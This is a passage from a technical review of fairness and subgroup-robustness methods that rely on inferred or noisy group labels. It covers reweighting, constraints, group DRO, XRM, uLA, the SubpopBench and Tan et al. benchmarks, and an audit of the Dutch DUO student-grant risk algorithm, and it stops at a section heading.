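Jiang and colleagues kept this algorithm and its settings fixed and changed only the group labels, in both the training and validation data. The first set of labels came from K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. For the second, they labeled examples as minority-group if an ordinary model misclassified them. The third came from CLIP, which compared each image with descriptions such as "a photo of a bird on water". The label columns below show the share of correct labels in the group that each source labeled least accurately, and the other columns show the classifier's worst-group accuracy.

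| Source of group labels | Waterbirds, labels | Waterbirds, classifier | CelebA, labels | CelebA, classifier | MetaShift, labels | MetaShift, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary prompt tuning) | – | 58.4% | – | 23.9% | – | 90.8% |
| K-means | 17.9% | 47.8% | 62.4% | 83.9% | 13.3% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary model's errors | 16.1% | 63.2% | 16.5% | 55.6% | 40.3% | 91.6% |
| CLIP | 72.0% | 86.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 85.3% | 93.8% |
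| True labels | 100% | 87.1% | 100% | 88.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The classifier did about as well with CLIP's labels as with the true labels on all three datasets. On Waterbirds, it did worse with K-means labels than with no reweighting. MetaShift is a weak test of the labels, because ordinary prompt tuning already scored 90.8%.

CLIP mislabelled 28% of one Waterbirds group, but this lowered the classifier's score by less than a point, possibly because the errors weren't random. The classifier uses CLIP's image features, so a background that CLIP mislabels may not skew the classifier's prediction. If so, the same labels might work less well for a different kind of network.

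The comparison also favours CLIP because it was given the name of the bias, while K-means and the error-based method had to find the bias unaided. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the attribute's name and works only if CLIP can recognise the attribute.

### Penalties and constraints

Wang and colleagues tested constraints on the Adult dataset that required each of three racial groups to have a true positive rate close to or above the overall rate. They then changed the group labels of between 10% and 50% of people to a random wrong group.

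The constraint raised the error rate only from 14.5% to 14.6% when applied to the true groups. With wrong labels, the error rate stayed close to this and the model satisfied the constraint on the labelled groups. But it violated the constraint on the true groups more and more as the share of wrong labels grew. The same happened with Taiwanese credit card customers grouped by education. The constraints allowed some slack, so smaller measured gaps may explain part of this.

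Wang and colleagues propose two stricter constraints. The first must hold for every possible group whose make-up is within a set distance of the inferred group's. The second uses a small dataset with both true and inferred labels to estimate how the two are related, and must hold for every way of dividing the predictions between the true groups that fits these estimates. Models trained with either constraint satisfied the original constraint on the true groups on average at every noise level, but had higher error rates. The second constraint led to a lower error rate than the first.

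The loan example shows why accuracy falls. If the lender approves 51 people from each inferred group, the known values of $p$ and $q$ are compatible with any true gap from −51 to +50 points. Only a model that approves nearly everyone or nearly no one would satisfy a constraint that must hold in the worst case. More accurate labels narrow the range, so the constraint reduces accuracy less. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) instead estimates how the label errors change the fairness measure and rewrites the constraint to match. This method also works for attributes with more than two values.

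### Using only the labels that a classifier is sure about

An attribute classifier, which predicts the protected attribute from other features, can produce labels when only some people have disclosed theirs. In *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2023) trained one on the 20% of each dataset that had group labels and applied it to the rest. They then trained models with the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues.

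Their method, FairDSR, uses only the people whose group the classifier can predict with confidence. It runs each person's data through the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off, and averages the predictions. The uncertainty is

$$u = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the average probability of belonging to group $a$. The method drops people whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The best threshold was 0.30 on Adult, which corresponds to the classifier being about 91% sure, and 0.60 on COMPAS, which corresponds to about 71%. Another version keeps everyone but gives more weight to people whose group is less uncertain.

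| Group labels used for the constraint | Adult, accuracy | Adult, parity gap | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no constraint) | 85.1% | 17.1 points | 68.1% | 28.5 points |
| True labels | 82.9% | 0.5 | 63.4% | 3.2 |
| Predicted labels | 82.9% | 0.9 | 63.4% | 4.9 |
| Predicted labels, confident ones only | 83.0% | 0.7 | 67.6% | 8.5 |
| Predicted labels, weighted by confidence | 84.6% | 3.2 | 67.2% | 2.7 |

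Using predicted group labels nearly closed the parity gap between the true groups, although the attribute classifier was right for only 85% of people on Adult and 72% on COMPAS. These models were logistic regressions, which have less freedom than larger models to treat wrongly labelled people differently. Using predicted labels can worsen other fairness measures more. On COMPAS, the gap in true positive rates was 3.9 points with true labels and 9.9 with predicted ones.

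Kenfack and colleagues report that FairDSR can do better than fairness constraints that use the true labels. On COMPAS, the weighted version had higher accuracy and a smaller parity gap, but its gap in true positive rates was 6.9 points, compared with 3.9 with true labels. Dropping people whose inferred labels were uncertain gave higher accuracy on COMPAS but a larger parity gap, so it isn't clearly better.

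The researchers also suggest that a model can hardly discriminate between groups that its features don't reveal. On the law school data, the attribute classifier was right only 55% of the time, and an ordinary model had a parity gap of just 1.4 points. COMPAS doesn't fit this pattern. Its groups were fairly hard to predict, but it had the largest gap of the five datasets.

### Estimating the error rates without true labels

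Correcting for wrong labels requires knowing how often they are wrong. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, estimate this from how often several attribute classifiers agree.

Suppose two groups are equally common and two classifiers are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of cases. Someone who sees only this agreement rate can work out the 70% accuracy, assuming the classifiers are better than chance. That accuracy gives $p - q = 0.4$, so a measured gap of 8 points means a true gap of $8 / 0.4 = 20$ points.

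In general, the groups differ in size and the classifiers may be wrong more often for one group. Three classifiers are then both necessary and sufficient. With $T[a,\tilde{a}]$ as the probability that a classifier labels a member of group $a$ as $\tilde{a}$, the frequency of each pattern of answers is

$$P(\tilde{a}_1,\tilde{a}_2,\tilde{a}_3) = \sum_a P(A=a)\,T[a,\tilde{a}_1]\,T[a,\tilde{a}_2]\,T[a,\tilde{a}_3]$$

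The method counts how often each pattern occurs and solves for the unknowns. It assumes that the classifiers are better than chance and that, within each true group, their errors are independent and equally frequent.

On COMPAS, Zhu and colleagues used three classifiers that guess race from names and are right 69% of the time on average. Without correction, the measured parity gaps for seven models were off by 41–51% of the true gap. The correction reduced this error to 11–31%, while counting people as fractional members of each group, as Chen and colleagues proposed, increased it to 58–67%. The correction helped even though the independence assumption is doubtful here, since classifiers that all use names probably make many of the same mistakes.

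Zhu and colleagues also used the correction when training a model to recognise smiles in CelebA. A constraint on uncorrected labels left a gap of 5.8 points between men and women, with 84.2% accuracy. Six versions of the corrected constraint left gaps of 1.5–4.5 points, with 84.7–86.0% accuracy. With true labels, the gap was 2.1 points and accuracy was 86.5%. This was an easier test, because the researchers used one real classifier and simulated the other two.

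They recommend inaccurate classifiers partly for privacy, since an accurate one reveals information that people may not have agreed to share.

### Adversarial training

If the label errors are random, the earlier derivation applies to the whole representation that the adversary sees. With $z$ as a value of the representation,

$$P(z \mid \hat{A}=1) - P(z \mid \hat{A}=0) = (p-q)\left[P(z \mid A=1) - P(z \mid A=0)\right]$$

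A representation that contains no information about the inferred group therefore contains none about the true group either, unless $p = q$. In practice, wrong labels make the groups look more alike, so the adversary may fail to tell them apart even though the representation still contains some information about group membership.

Label errors that depend on the features are harder to deal with. If race labels are inferred from zip codes, the model can remove information about zip codes and still keep clues to race from surnames or shopping habits.

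Kenfack and colleagues tested FairDA, which trains an adversary with group labels transferred from another dataset. It reduced the parity gap from 17.1 to 8.7 points on Adult and from 28.5 to 22.9 on COMPAS, much less than constraints on predicted labels did. They had to write their own version of FairDA, so the implementation may explain part of the difference. Using clusters as group labels did reduce the gap in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments, but the adversary there had little effect when trained with the true labels.

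### Group DRO

In the Waterbirds example with 10% of backgrounds mislabelled, only 32% of the waterbirds labelled as on land are actually on land. Suppose the model has a loss of 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.2 on waterbirds on water. The inferred land group then has an average loss of 0.78, still higher than the inferred water group's 0.21, so group DRO correctly gives it more weight. But about two-thirds of that weight goes to waterbirds that are actually on water.

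In earlier experiments, group DRO's performance depended heavily on the source of the labels. On Waterbirds, it did much worse with GEORGE's clusters than with the true groups, but just as well with the groups from Kim and colleagues' keywords.

Inferred groups can also collect examples with wrong task labels, especially if the groups come from a model's errors. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) tested this with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100. When 20% of the task labels in one of the large groups were wrong, that group kept the highest loss, so group DRO trained only on it and ignored the small group, even though group DRO is usually used to protect small groups.

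### Last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for a small dataset. If the developer knows which attribute matters and can see it in the data, labelling a few hundred examples by hand may be easier than correcting for wrong labels.

*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) tested what happens when some group labels are wrong. Giving small groups more weight and discarding data from large groups produced similar worst-group accuracy, which fell similarly for both as the noise increased. Discarding data also made the results vary more, because they depended on which examples were left. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) notes that the two approaches are equivalent with unlimited data.

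The 2024 study of domain label noise recommends ignoring noisy group labels completely. Its method infers new labels with a heavily restricted model, which separates examples that have the spurious feature from those that don't. On most datasets, this performed almost as well as using correct group labels, and on Waterbirds it performed slightly better.

Published results for the same type of network suggest a larger drop in performance on CelebA. Jiang and colleagues list 88.3% for last-layer retraining with true labels and 82.2% for automatic feature reweighting, which relies on a first model's errors. On Waterbirds, the figures are 92.9% and 90.4%.

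### Group-specific thresholds

Group-specific thresholds require group labels both to choose the thresholds and to make each prediction. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies the case where only the labels used to choose the thresholds are wrong. For example, an employer might choose thresholds using an old dataset that records sex unreliably, but know the sex of each new applicant.

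They prove that adjusting a model for equalized odds can't increase its gaps in true and false positive rates if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same true group and task label, the original prediction is independent of the inferred group.
- For each task label, the shares of wrong group labels in the two groups add up to no more than 100%, and neither is 100%.

Random errors in the inferred labels make the original model look fairer than it is, so the method corrects it too little. With 50% of the labels flipped, the groups look identical and the method usually makes no correction. If either condition fails, the gaps between groups can grow.

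Awasthi and colleagues tested this on data from 1,885 people, predicting whether each had used a certain drug in the past decade. A classifier inferred their gender from two personality traits and was wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, thresholds based on the inferred gender reduced the gender gap in true positive rates from 8.5 to 7.6 percentage points and the gap in false positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5. The error rate for predicting drug use rose from 31.7% to 33.9%, while thresholds based on true gender raised it to 35.2%.

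The results were much worse when the researchers changed group labels only for people the model had misclassified. On the Adult dataset, the gaps grew sharply even when they changed only a moderate number of labels. Groups inferred from a model's errors have the same weakness, because their labels depend directly on the model's predictions.

If the true group is also unknown at prediction time, the system has to apply thresholds to inferred groups. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) tested a version that adds a fixed amount to the score of everyone in the same proxy group. Their main goal was accurate coverage, meaning that the share of positive predictions in each group matches the share of actual positives. In one experiment, a classifier recommended local businesses, the true groups were small, medium and large businesses, and the proxy was the number of photos that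 users had uploaded. The table shows the average error over the true groups, in percentage points.

| Goal | True groups | Proxy groups | No adjustment | Adjusted by proxy | Adjusted by true group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate coverage | Business size | Number of photos | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| Accurate coverage | Sex (Adult) | Race | 2.82 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| Accurate coverage | Race (Adult) | Sex | 3.73 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
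| Equal opportunity | Sex (Adult) | Race | 6.04 | 5.58 | 0.43 |
| Equal opportunity | Race (Adult) | Sex | 8.66 | 8.53 | 4.71 |

Gupta and colleagues were surprised that race and sex worked as proxies for each other. They probably worked because the original model gave too few or too many positive predictions overall, so adjusting almost any groups would help. The proxies barely improved equal opportunity, which depends on differences between the groups themselves.

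Small groups caused a further problem. When the researchers adjusted the scores separately for each of 24 languages, the coverage error fell to zero on the training data but rose from 24.0 to 25.3 points on the test data. The researchers used the true language labels here, so more accurate labels wouldn't have prevented the increase.

### Concept erasure

Linear concept erasure removes the direction along which the groups' average representations differ. With random label errors, the derivation gives

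$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \hat{A}=1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \hat{A}=0] = (p-q)\left(\mathbb{E}[x \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid A=0]\right)$$

With inferred labels, the difference between groups is smaller but points in the same direction, so with enough data the edit is the same as with the true labels. Noisier labels require more data to estimate that direction accurately.

Systematic errors in the inferred labels change the direction that the method erases. Suppose the true groups differ by 1 unit on each of two numbers, after rescaling the data to vary equally in all directions. If an algorithm infers the groups mainly from the first number, the inferred groups might differ by 1.5 units on it and 0.5 on the second. Erasing the direction of that inferred difference leaves about 45% of the true difference in place. The guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the group then holds only for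 the inferred groups.

### How well each technique adapts

| Technique | Labels it needs | Effect of wrong labels | Evidence with imperfect labels | Suitability for inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and resampling | Every training example | Large group dilutes the small one | Direct comparison of label sources on images | Good if the labels for a named attribute are accurate |
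| Penalties and constraints | Every training example | Measured gap can close while the true one remains | Random errors and attribute classifiers | Good, especially if the error rates are known |
| Adversarial training | Every example the adversary learns from | Information about the true group can remain | Transferred labels, clusters and topics | Uncertain |
| Group DRO | Every training example | Extra weight goes to the wrong examples | Clusters and keywords | Good with accurate labels, risky with wrong task labels |
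| Last-layer retraining | A small dataset | Small groups get too little weight | Random errors and error-based labels | Good, but true labels may be affordable |
| Group-specific thresholds | Data for setting thresholds, and every new case | Correction is too weak or wrong | Attribute classifiers and proxies | Limited unless true labels are available for new cases |
| Linear concept erasure | Data for fitting the edit | Systematic errors change what it removes | Mathematical argument only | Promising if errors are random |

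## Benchmarks that compare the methods under equal conditions

Most scores in the earlier sections come from papers that each introduce a method, whereas a benchmark tests many methods under the same conditions.

### How group labels return through tuning

Many methods that train without group labels still use them for tuning, which can change the results a lot. Suppose a developer trains a hair-colour classifier with two settings and tests both versions on 1,000 validation photographs. The table shows how many people in each group each version classifies correctly. Both versions are as accurate for dark-haired men as for dark-haired women.

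| Setting | Dark-haired people (850) | Blond women (140) | Blond men (10) | Average accuracy | Accuracy on all blond people | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 833 | 119 | 4 | 95.6% | 82.0% | 40% |
| B | 799 | 133 | 8 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 80% |

Setting A has higher average accuracy, and setting B has higher worst-group accuracy. The developer can calculate worst-group accuracy only by knowing which of the blond people are men, so choosing B for its worst-group accuracy uses group labels, even if the training algorithm never received any. A paper could report a worst-group accuracy of either 40% or 80% for the same method, depending on which setting the developer chose.

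Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that worst-group accuracy drops by over 20 points when researchers choose settings by average accuracy.

### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench, a benchmark that compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then retrained the algorithm with the best combination using three random seeds. They trained over 10,000 models in total.

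The benchmark repeats the comparison with different access to group labels. Without group labels, methods such as group DRO treat each task label as a group. The table compares worst-group accuracy with all group labels and with none. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the model must recognise patients with no abnormal finding, and the groups combine race and sex.

| Method | Waterbirds, all labels | Waterbirds, none | CelebA, all labels | CelebA, none | CheXpert, all labels | CheXpert, none |
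|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 69.1% | 62.6% | 57.6% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.2% | 75.0% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.0% | 71.2% | 70.0% | 48.3% | 61.3% | 60.4% |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 71.9% | 89.7% | 69.6% | 75.7% | 73.7% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 73.1% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 74.5% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 73.7% | 71.7% | 75.8% |

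The scores with all labels are a best case, because the researchers chose those models by their accuracy on the test set.

On CelebA, reweighting and group DRO lost about 20 points without group labels. On CheXpert they lost almost nothing, probably because about 90% of its images belong to one class and balancing the classes fixes most of the problem. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, which were designed for training without group labels, did worse than ordinary training on CelebA when they had no group labels for tuning either. Last-layer retraining was the best or nearly the best method without group labels on all three datasets, though on Waterbirds it probably benefited from the balanced validation set.

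The paper also reports averages over all 12 datasets, but its tables give conflicting results for three of these. For example, one table lists a worst-group accuracy of 83.1% for ordinary training on a set of clinical notes, and another lists 18.7%. The averages are therefore less reliable than the results for single datasets.

Pretraining data can matter as much as the method. With ordinary training and no group labels, one type of network scored 49.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion. This makes it hard to compare methods that start from different pretrained networks.

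### Which kinds of bias the methods can fix

Yang and colleagues explain the differences between datasets by splitting the probability of a label $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Here $x_{\text{core}}$ is the true signal and $a$ is the bias attribute. The first factor should be the same in new data. The middle factor can change if the attribute is spuriously correlated with the label, or if some of its values are rare in training. The last factor changes if some classes are rarer in training than in new data. New data may also contain attribute values that never appeared in training, such as a new kind of background.

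To see where correction helps, the researchers separated a network's features from its final classifier, then trained one on balanced data and the other in the ordinary way. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

| Problem in the training data | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
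| Rare attribute values | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Rare classes | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Missing attribute values | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Similarly, the published algorithms consistently beat ordinary training on spurious correlations and rare classes, but they barely helped with rare attribute values and did not help with missing ones.

Waterbirds is an extreme case, with a spurious correlation of 0.67 on a scale where 1 means the attribute and the label match perfectly. None of the nine other datasets the researchers could measure exceeds 0.13.

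### Choosing a model by its worst class

When there are no group labels, SubpopBench uses worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. This is the model's lowest accuracy on any class, so calculating it requires only task labels. In the hair-colour example, setting A has 82% accuracy on its worst class, blond people, while setting B has 94% on both classes, so B is chosen without using anyone's sex.

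Yang and colleagues tested rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with stopping at the best possible moment.

| Stop at the highest | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Average accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 30.9 | 10.2 |

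Worst-class accuracy was the best of the 14 rules on ten of the 12 datasets. When the researchers also used it to choose settings, average worst-group accuracy was less than two points lower than with labelled validation data.

The rule can still select a setting that has low accuracy on a very small group. Suppose that under a third setting, the model correctly classifies 816 dark-haired people, 138 blond women and 4 blond men. Its worst-class accuracy is 94.7%, so the rule selects it over setting B, but its worst-group accuracy is only 40%. Even a model that got all ten blond men wrong would lose only 6.7 points of accuracy on the blond class.

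### When worst-group accuracy hides other errors

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower precision on their worst class, where precision is the share of predictions of that class that are correct.

On CheXpert, group DRO with group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 50.2% under ordinary training to 74.5%, but the lowest per-class precision fell from 37.6% to 28.3%. These precision figures are probably for the rarer class, patients with no finding. If so, about 72 of every 100 patients classified as having no finding did have one, compared with 62 under ordinary training. A hospital might reasonably prefer the ordinarily trained model despite its lower worst-group accuracy.

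Worst-group accuracy and the lowest precision can improve together. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining with group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.0% and the lowest precision from 60.7% to 77.5%.

### XRM: tuning by counting changed labels

Methods that infer groups from a model's errors usually need labelled validation data to decide when to stop training that model. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) argue that this defeats the purpose of inferring groups. On Waterbirds, they found that such a method reached 79% accuracy on the worst group if training stopped at exactly the right time and 68% otherwise.

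Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), works as follows:

1. Split the training data randomly in half and train one network on each half.
2. During training, have each network predict the labels of the half it doesn't train on. If a prediction differs from the current label, sometimes replace the label with the prediction.
3. Repeat this with different settings, and keep the pair of networks that ends with the most changed labels.
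4. Put every example whose original label either network gets wrong into one environment, and the rest into the other.

The probability of replacing a label is

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n}{n-1}$$

where $p$ is the network's confidence in its prediction and $n$ is the number of classes. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.8, and a confidence of 0.6 gives 0.2. If one network confidently calls a waterbird on land a landbird, the other will probably train on it as a landbird. That removes an exception to the spurious correlation, so both networks come to rely more on the background.

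Combining the two environments with the task labels gives groups for both the training and validation data. The next table shows the worst-group accuracy of group DRO with different groups.

| Groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | MetaShift | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task labels only | 67.3% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 66.6% | 72.5% | 9.9% |
| XRM | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
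| Human labels | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 80.3% | 10.1% |

Across seven datasets, group DRO averaged 78.1% with XRM's groups and 70.1% with human labels. This advantage comes entirely from the coloured-digits dataset, where the human labels divide the data in a way that doesn't suit group DRO. Without that dataset, the averages are 79.5% and 80.1%, so XRM's groups work about as well as human labels.

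XRM's groups worked less well with some other techniques. On CivilComments, discarding data until the groups were equal in size gave 44.6% with XRM's groups and 71.1% with human-labeled ones.

In Pezeshki and colleagues' results, XRM averaged 80.4% on the first four datasets in the table, and BAM, which also works without group labels, averaged 79.8%. They nonetheless describe Just Train Twice, which averaged 58.9%, as the next best method without group labels.

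XRM assumes that the networks' confident mistakes come from the bias, but wrong task labels could also cause them. The method also fails if the easiest feature to learn is the true signal. On the coloured digits where shape is the true signal, XRM with group DRO scored 71% and ordinary training 37%. On MCOLOR, where colour is the true signal, XRM scored 57% and ordinary training 85%. Lin and colleagues proved that you can't tell from the training data which case applies.

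### uLA: tuning against a biased classifier

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) uses a biased classifier for both training and tuning. Its method, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), usually starts by pretraining a network on the images without labels. It then freezes the network and fits a linear classifier to its features. This classifier tends to learn the spurious correlation, so its prediction $\hat{y}_{\text{bias}}$ serves as a proxy for the bias attribute.

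A second network $h$ starts from the same pretrained features and trains on the probabilities

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat{P}(y \mid \hat{y}_{\text{bias}})\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that 95% of the images the biased classifier calls landbirds are landbirds and 5% are waterbirds. With $\eta = 1$, the correction gives "landbird" a head start of $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$ on these images. For a waterbird on land, the network has to score "waterbird" 2.9 higher than "landbird" just to make the two equally likely. This forces it to learn from the bird. The correction is dropped when the finished model makes predictions.

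For tuning, uLA groups the validation images by their task label and the biased classifier's prediction, which gives four groups on Waterbirds. It then selects the model with the highest accuracy on its worst group, or the highest average accuracy across groups if there are many classes.

| Method | Group labels in tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskTune | No | 86.4% | 78.0% |
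| uLA | No | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO (labels in training too) | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% |

MaskTune trains a model, hides the parts of each image that the model relies on, and then trains again. uLA did about as well as MaskTune on Waterbirds and much better on CelebA, though its CelebA results varied by several points between runs.

Pretraining without labels seems to make the tuning rule more reliable. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this on small photographs in which a type of distortion, such as blur, is spuriously linked to the object. The correlation between the rule's score and test accuracy was 0.82 with this pretraining and 0.69 when they trained the biased network on the task labels from the start. A network trained on the labels from the start can memorise the photographs that break this link, and its predictions then don't reveal the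 bias.

The researchers also used photographs of objects held by a robot arm, with some combinations of shape and colour missing from the training data. When each shape appeared in three of six colours, uLA scored 80.5%, while ordinary training scored 47.7% and group DRO 46.0%. But the comparison wasn't equal, because only uLA used the pretrained network. The researchers' own tests indicate that the gain came from pretraining, not from the correction.

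### How papers report one another's results

Papers often copy scores from earlier papers, and they don't always agree about which group labels a method used. *Let Samples Speak* lists Just Train Twice as using no group labels in validation, but the ZIN paper says that Just Train Twice tunes on a validation set with group labels. The original results support the ZIN paper, since the usual figure of 86.7% for Just Train Twice depends on those labels.

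| Results from | How they tuned Just Train Twice | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (original paper) | Worst-group accuracy, with group labels | 86.7% |
| Liu and colleagues (original paper) | Average accuracy | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Worst-group accuracy, with group labels | 71.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Worst-class accuracy | 71.2% |

Pezeshki and colleagues list 86.7% for Just Train Twice with validation labels and 71.2% without them. Most of this 15.5-point difference must come from other parts of the experimental setup, because in SubpopBench the method matched the lower figure without the labels and did no better with them. SubpopBench tried only 16 combinations of settings, which may be too few for a method that depends so much on when its first model stops training.

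The baseline results are also described inconsistently. The uLA paper (Tsirigotis and colleagues) and the XRM paper (Pezeshki and colleagues) both list ordinary training at 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, the same figures as in the Just Train Twice paper. The uLA paper says these results used no validation labels, while the XRM paper says they did. The uLA paper also lists ordinary training tuned with group labels, at 86.7% and 77.8%. The difference would show a large benefit from labelled tuning only if the uLA paper's description of the lower figures is right.

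A weak baseline copied from earlier work can also make a new method look better. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.2% on Waterbirds for a method that needs group labels, 12.6 points above the 78.6% it takes from SubpopBench for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% with group DRO.

### Tuned ordinary training against 13 methods

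Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested whether mitigation methods beat ordinary training when both are carefully tuned. They used seven image datasets and allowed 100 to 200 combinations of settings for each method and dataset. The experiments took over 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

A method passes their test on a dataset if it improves results for both of the dataset's two groups. Suppose ordinary training is 90% accurate for men and 84% for women. A model with 91% and 86% passes, but one with 88% and 86% fails because it is less accurate for men, even though it narrows the gap. The table shows the number of datasets on which each method passed.

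| Method | What it does | Group labels | Datasets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters training images | None in training | 7 of 7 |
| FSCL | Brings features of the same class together across groups | Training | 4 of 7 |
| Mixup | Blends images from different groups | Training | 3 of 7 |
| Bias Mimicking | Resamples so that every class has the same mix of groups | Training | 3 of 7 |
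| LAFTR | Trains against an adversary | Training | 3 of 7 |
| Resampling | Balances the groups | Training | 2 of 7 |
| MCDP | Penalises the largest local gap between groups | Training | 2 of 7 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer | Data for the last layer | 2 of 7 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Trains one classifier per group | Training and prediction | 1 of 7 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to the worst group | Training | 1 of 7 |
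| OxonFair | Adjusts the finished model | Data for the adjustment | 1 of 6 |
| GapReg | Penalises gaps between groups | Training | 0 of 7 |
| FIS | Adds training examples that should improve fairness | Validation | 0 of 7 |

The paper says that every method except RandAugment uses group labels in training, but elsewhere it describes FIS as needing them only in validation. The benchmark includes none of the methods from the earlier sections that infer groups or reweight by error, so its results provide evidence about label-based methods and data augmentation, but little about most unsupervised mitigation. Even ordinary training depended on group labels, because the researchers chose its settings by its accuracy on each group.

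RandAugment improved overall performance by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. It helped both groups, but usually helped the group that already performed better more, so the gap in accuracy, or in AUC on the medical datasets, grew on five of the seven datasets. Tan and colleagues nonetheless say that it consistently narrows the differences between groups.

The optimiser (the algorithm that updates the network), its learning rate and the pretrained weights affected the results more than network size did. A paper that makes the same choices for every method may therefore unfairly favour some methods.

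Tan and colleagues also warn against relying on Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining raised accuracy on the worse-off group from 84.2% to 89.1% on Waterbirds, but left it almost unchanged on CelebA and lowered it from 66.3% to 62.5% on FairFace, a dataset of faces. These figures compare only two groups per dataset, so the 84.2% isn't comparable with the lower Waterbirds scores above, which compare four groups.

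The benchmark also includes vision-language models, which answer questions about images and were not trained on these tasks. On Waterbirds, the largest Qwen2.5-VL model scored 91.3% on the worse-off group, well above tuned ordinary training. When asked whether people in CelebA had wavy hair, it scored 66.0%, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training. Part of that difference may arise because a model trained on CelebA can learn what the annotators counted as wavy.

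Larger models weren't reliably fairer. The average gap between groups rose from 3.9 points in the smallest LLaVA model to 7.3 in the largest, but fell from 10.5 to 3.2 in Gemma 3. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

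## Audits of deployed systems without group labels

Auditors of deployed systems rarely have group labels for the people affected. They can look for clusters of people with unusual outcomes, as they did with a Dutch student-grant system, or estimate each person's group from other information, as American regulators have done with borrowers' race.

### How a Dutch agency scored students

DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, paid larger grants to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used an algorithm to help choose whose living arrangements to check. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm gave each student points for their age and their distance from their parents' address, sometimes added a small adjustment, and multiplied the total by a factor for their type of education.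 A score of 60 or more meant high risk.

For example, a 21-year-old who lived 3 km from their parents got 65 points. This was multiplied by 1.2 for a student at the lowest level of vocational education and by 0.8 for a university student, giving scores of 78 and 52. Only the vocational student counted as high risk.

The rules didn't mention origin, but journalists found that the agency's investigators often targeted students with a migration background. A review by PwC confirmed this. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the earlier evidence relied on surnames and assessments. The foundation Algorithm Audit then obtained figures from the national statistics office, which showed an even larger disparity.

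The government apologised in 2024. According to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB*, a Dutch court ruled in October 2024 that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid. In November, the education minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

Holstege and colleagues, who worked with Algorithm Audit, applied the unsupervised tool only after these decisions had been made, to see whether it would flag the same problem.

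### How the tool finds and tests clusters

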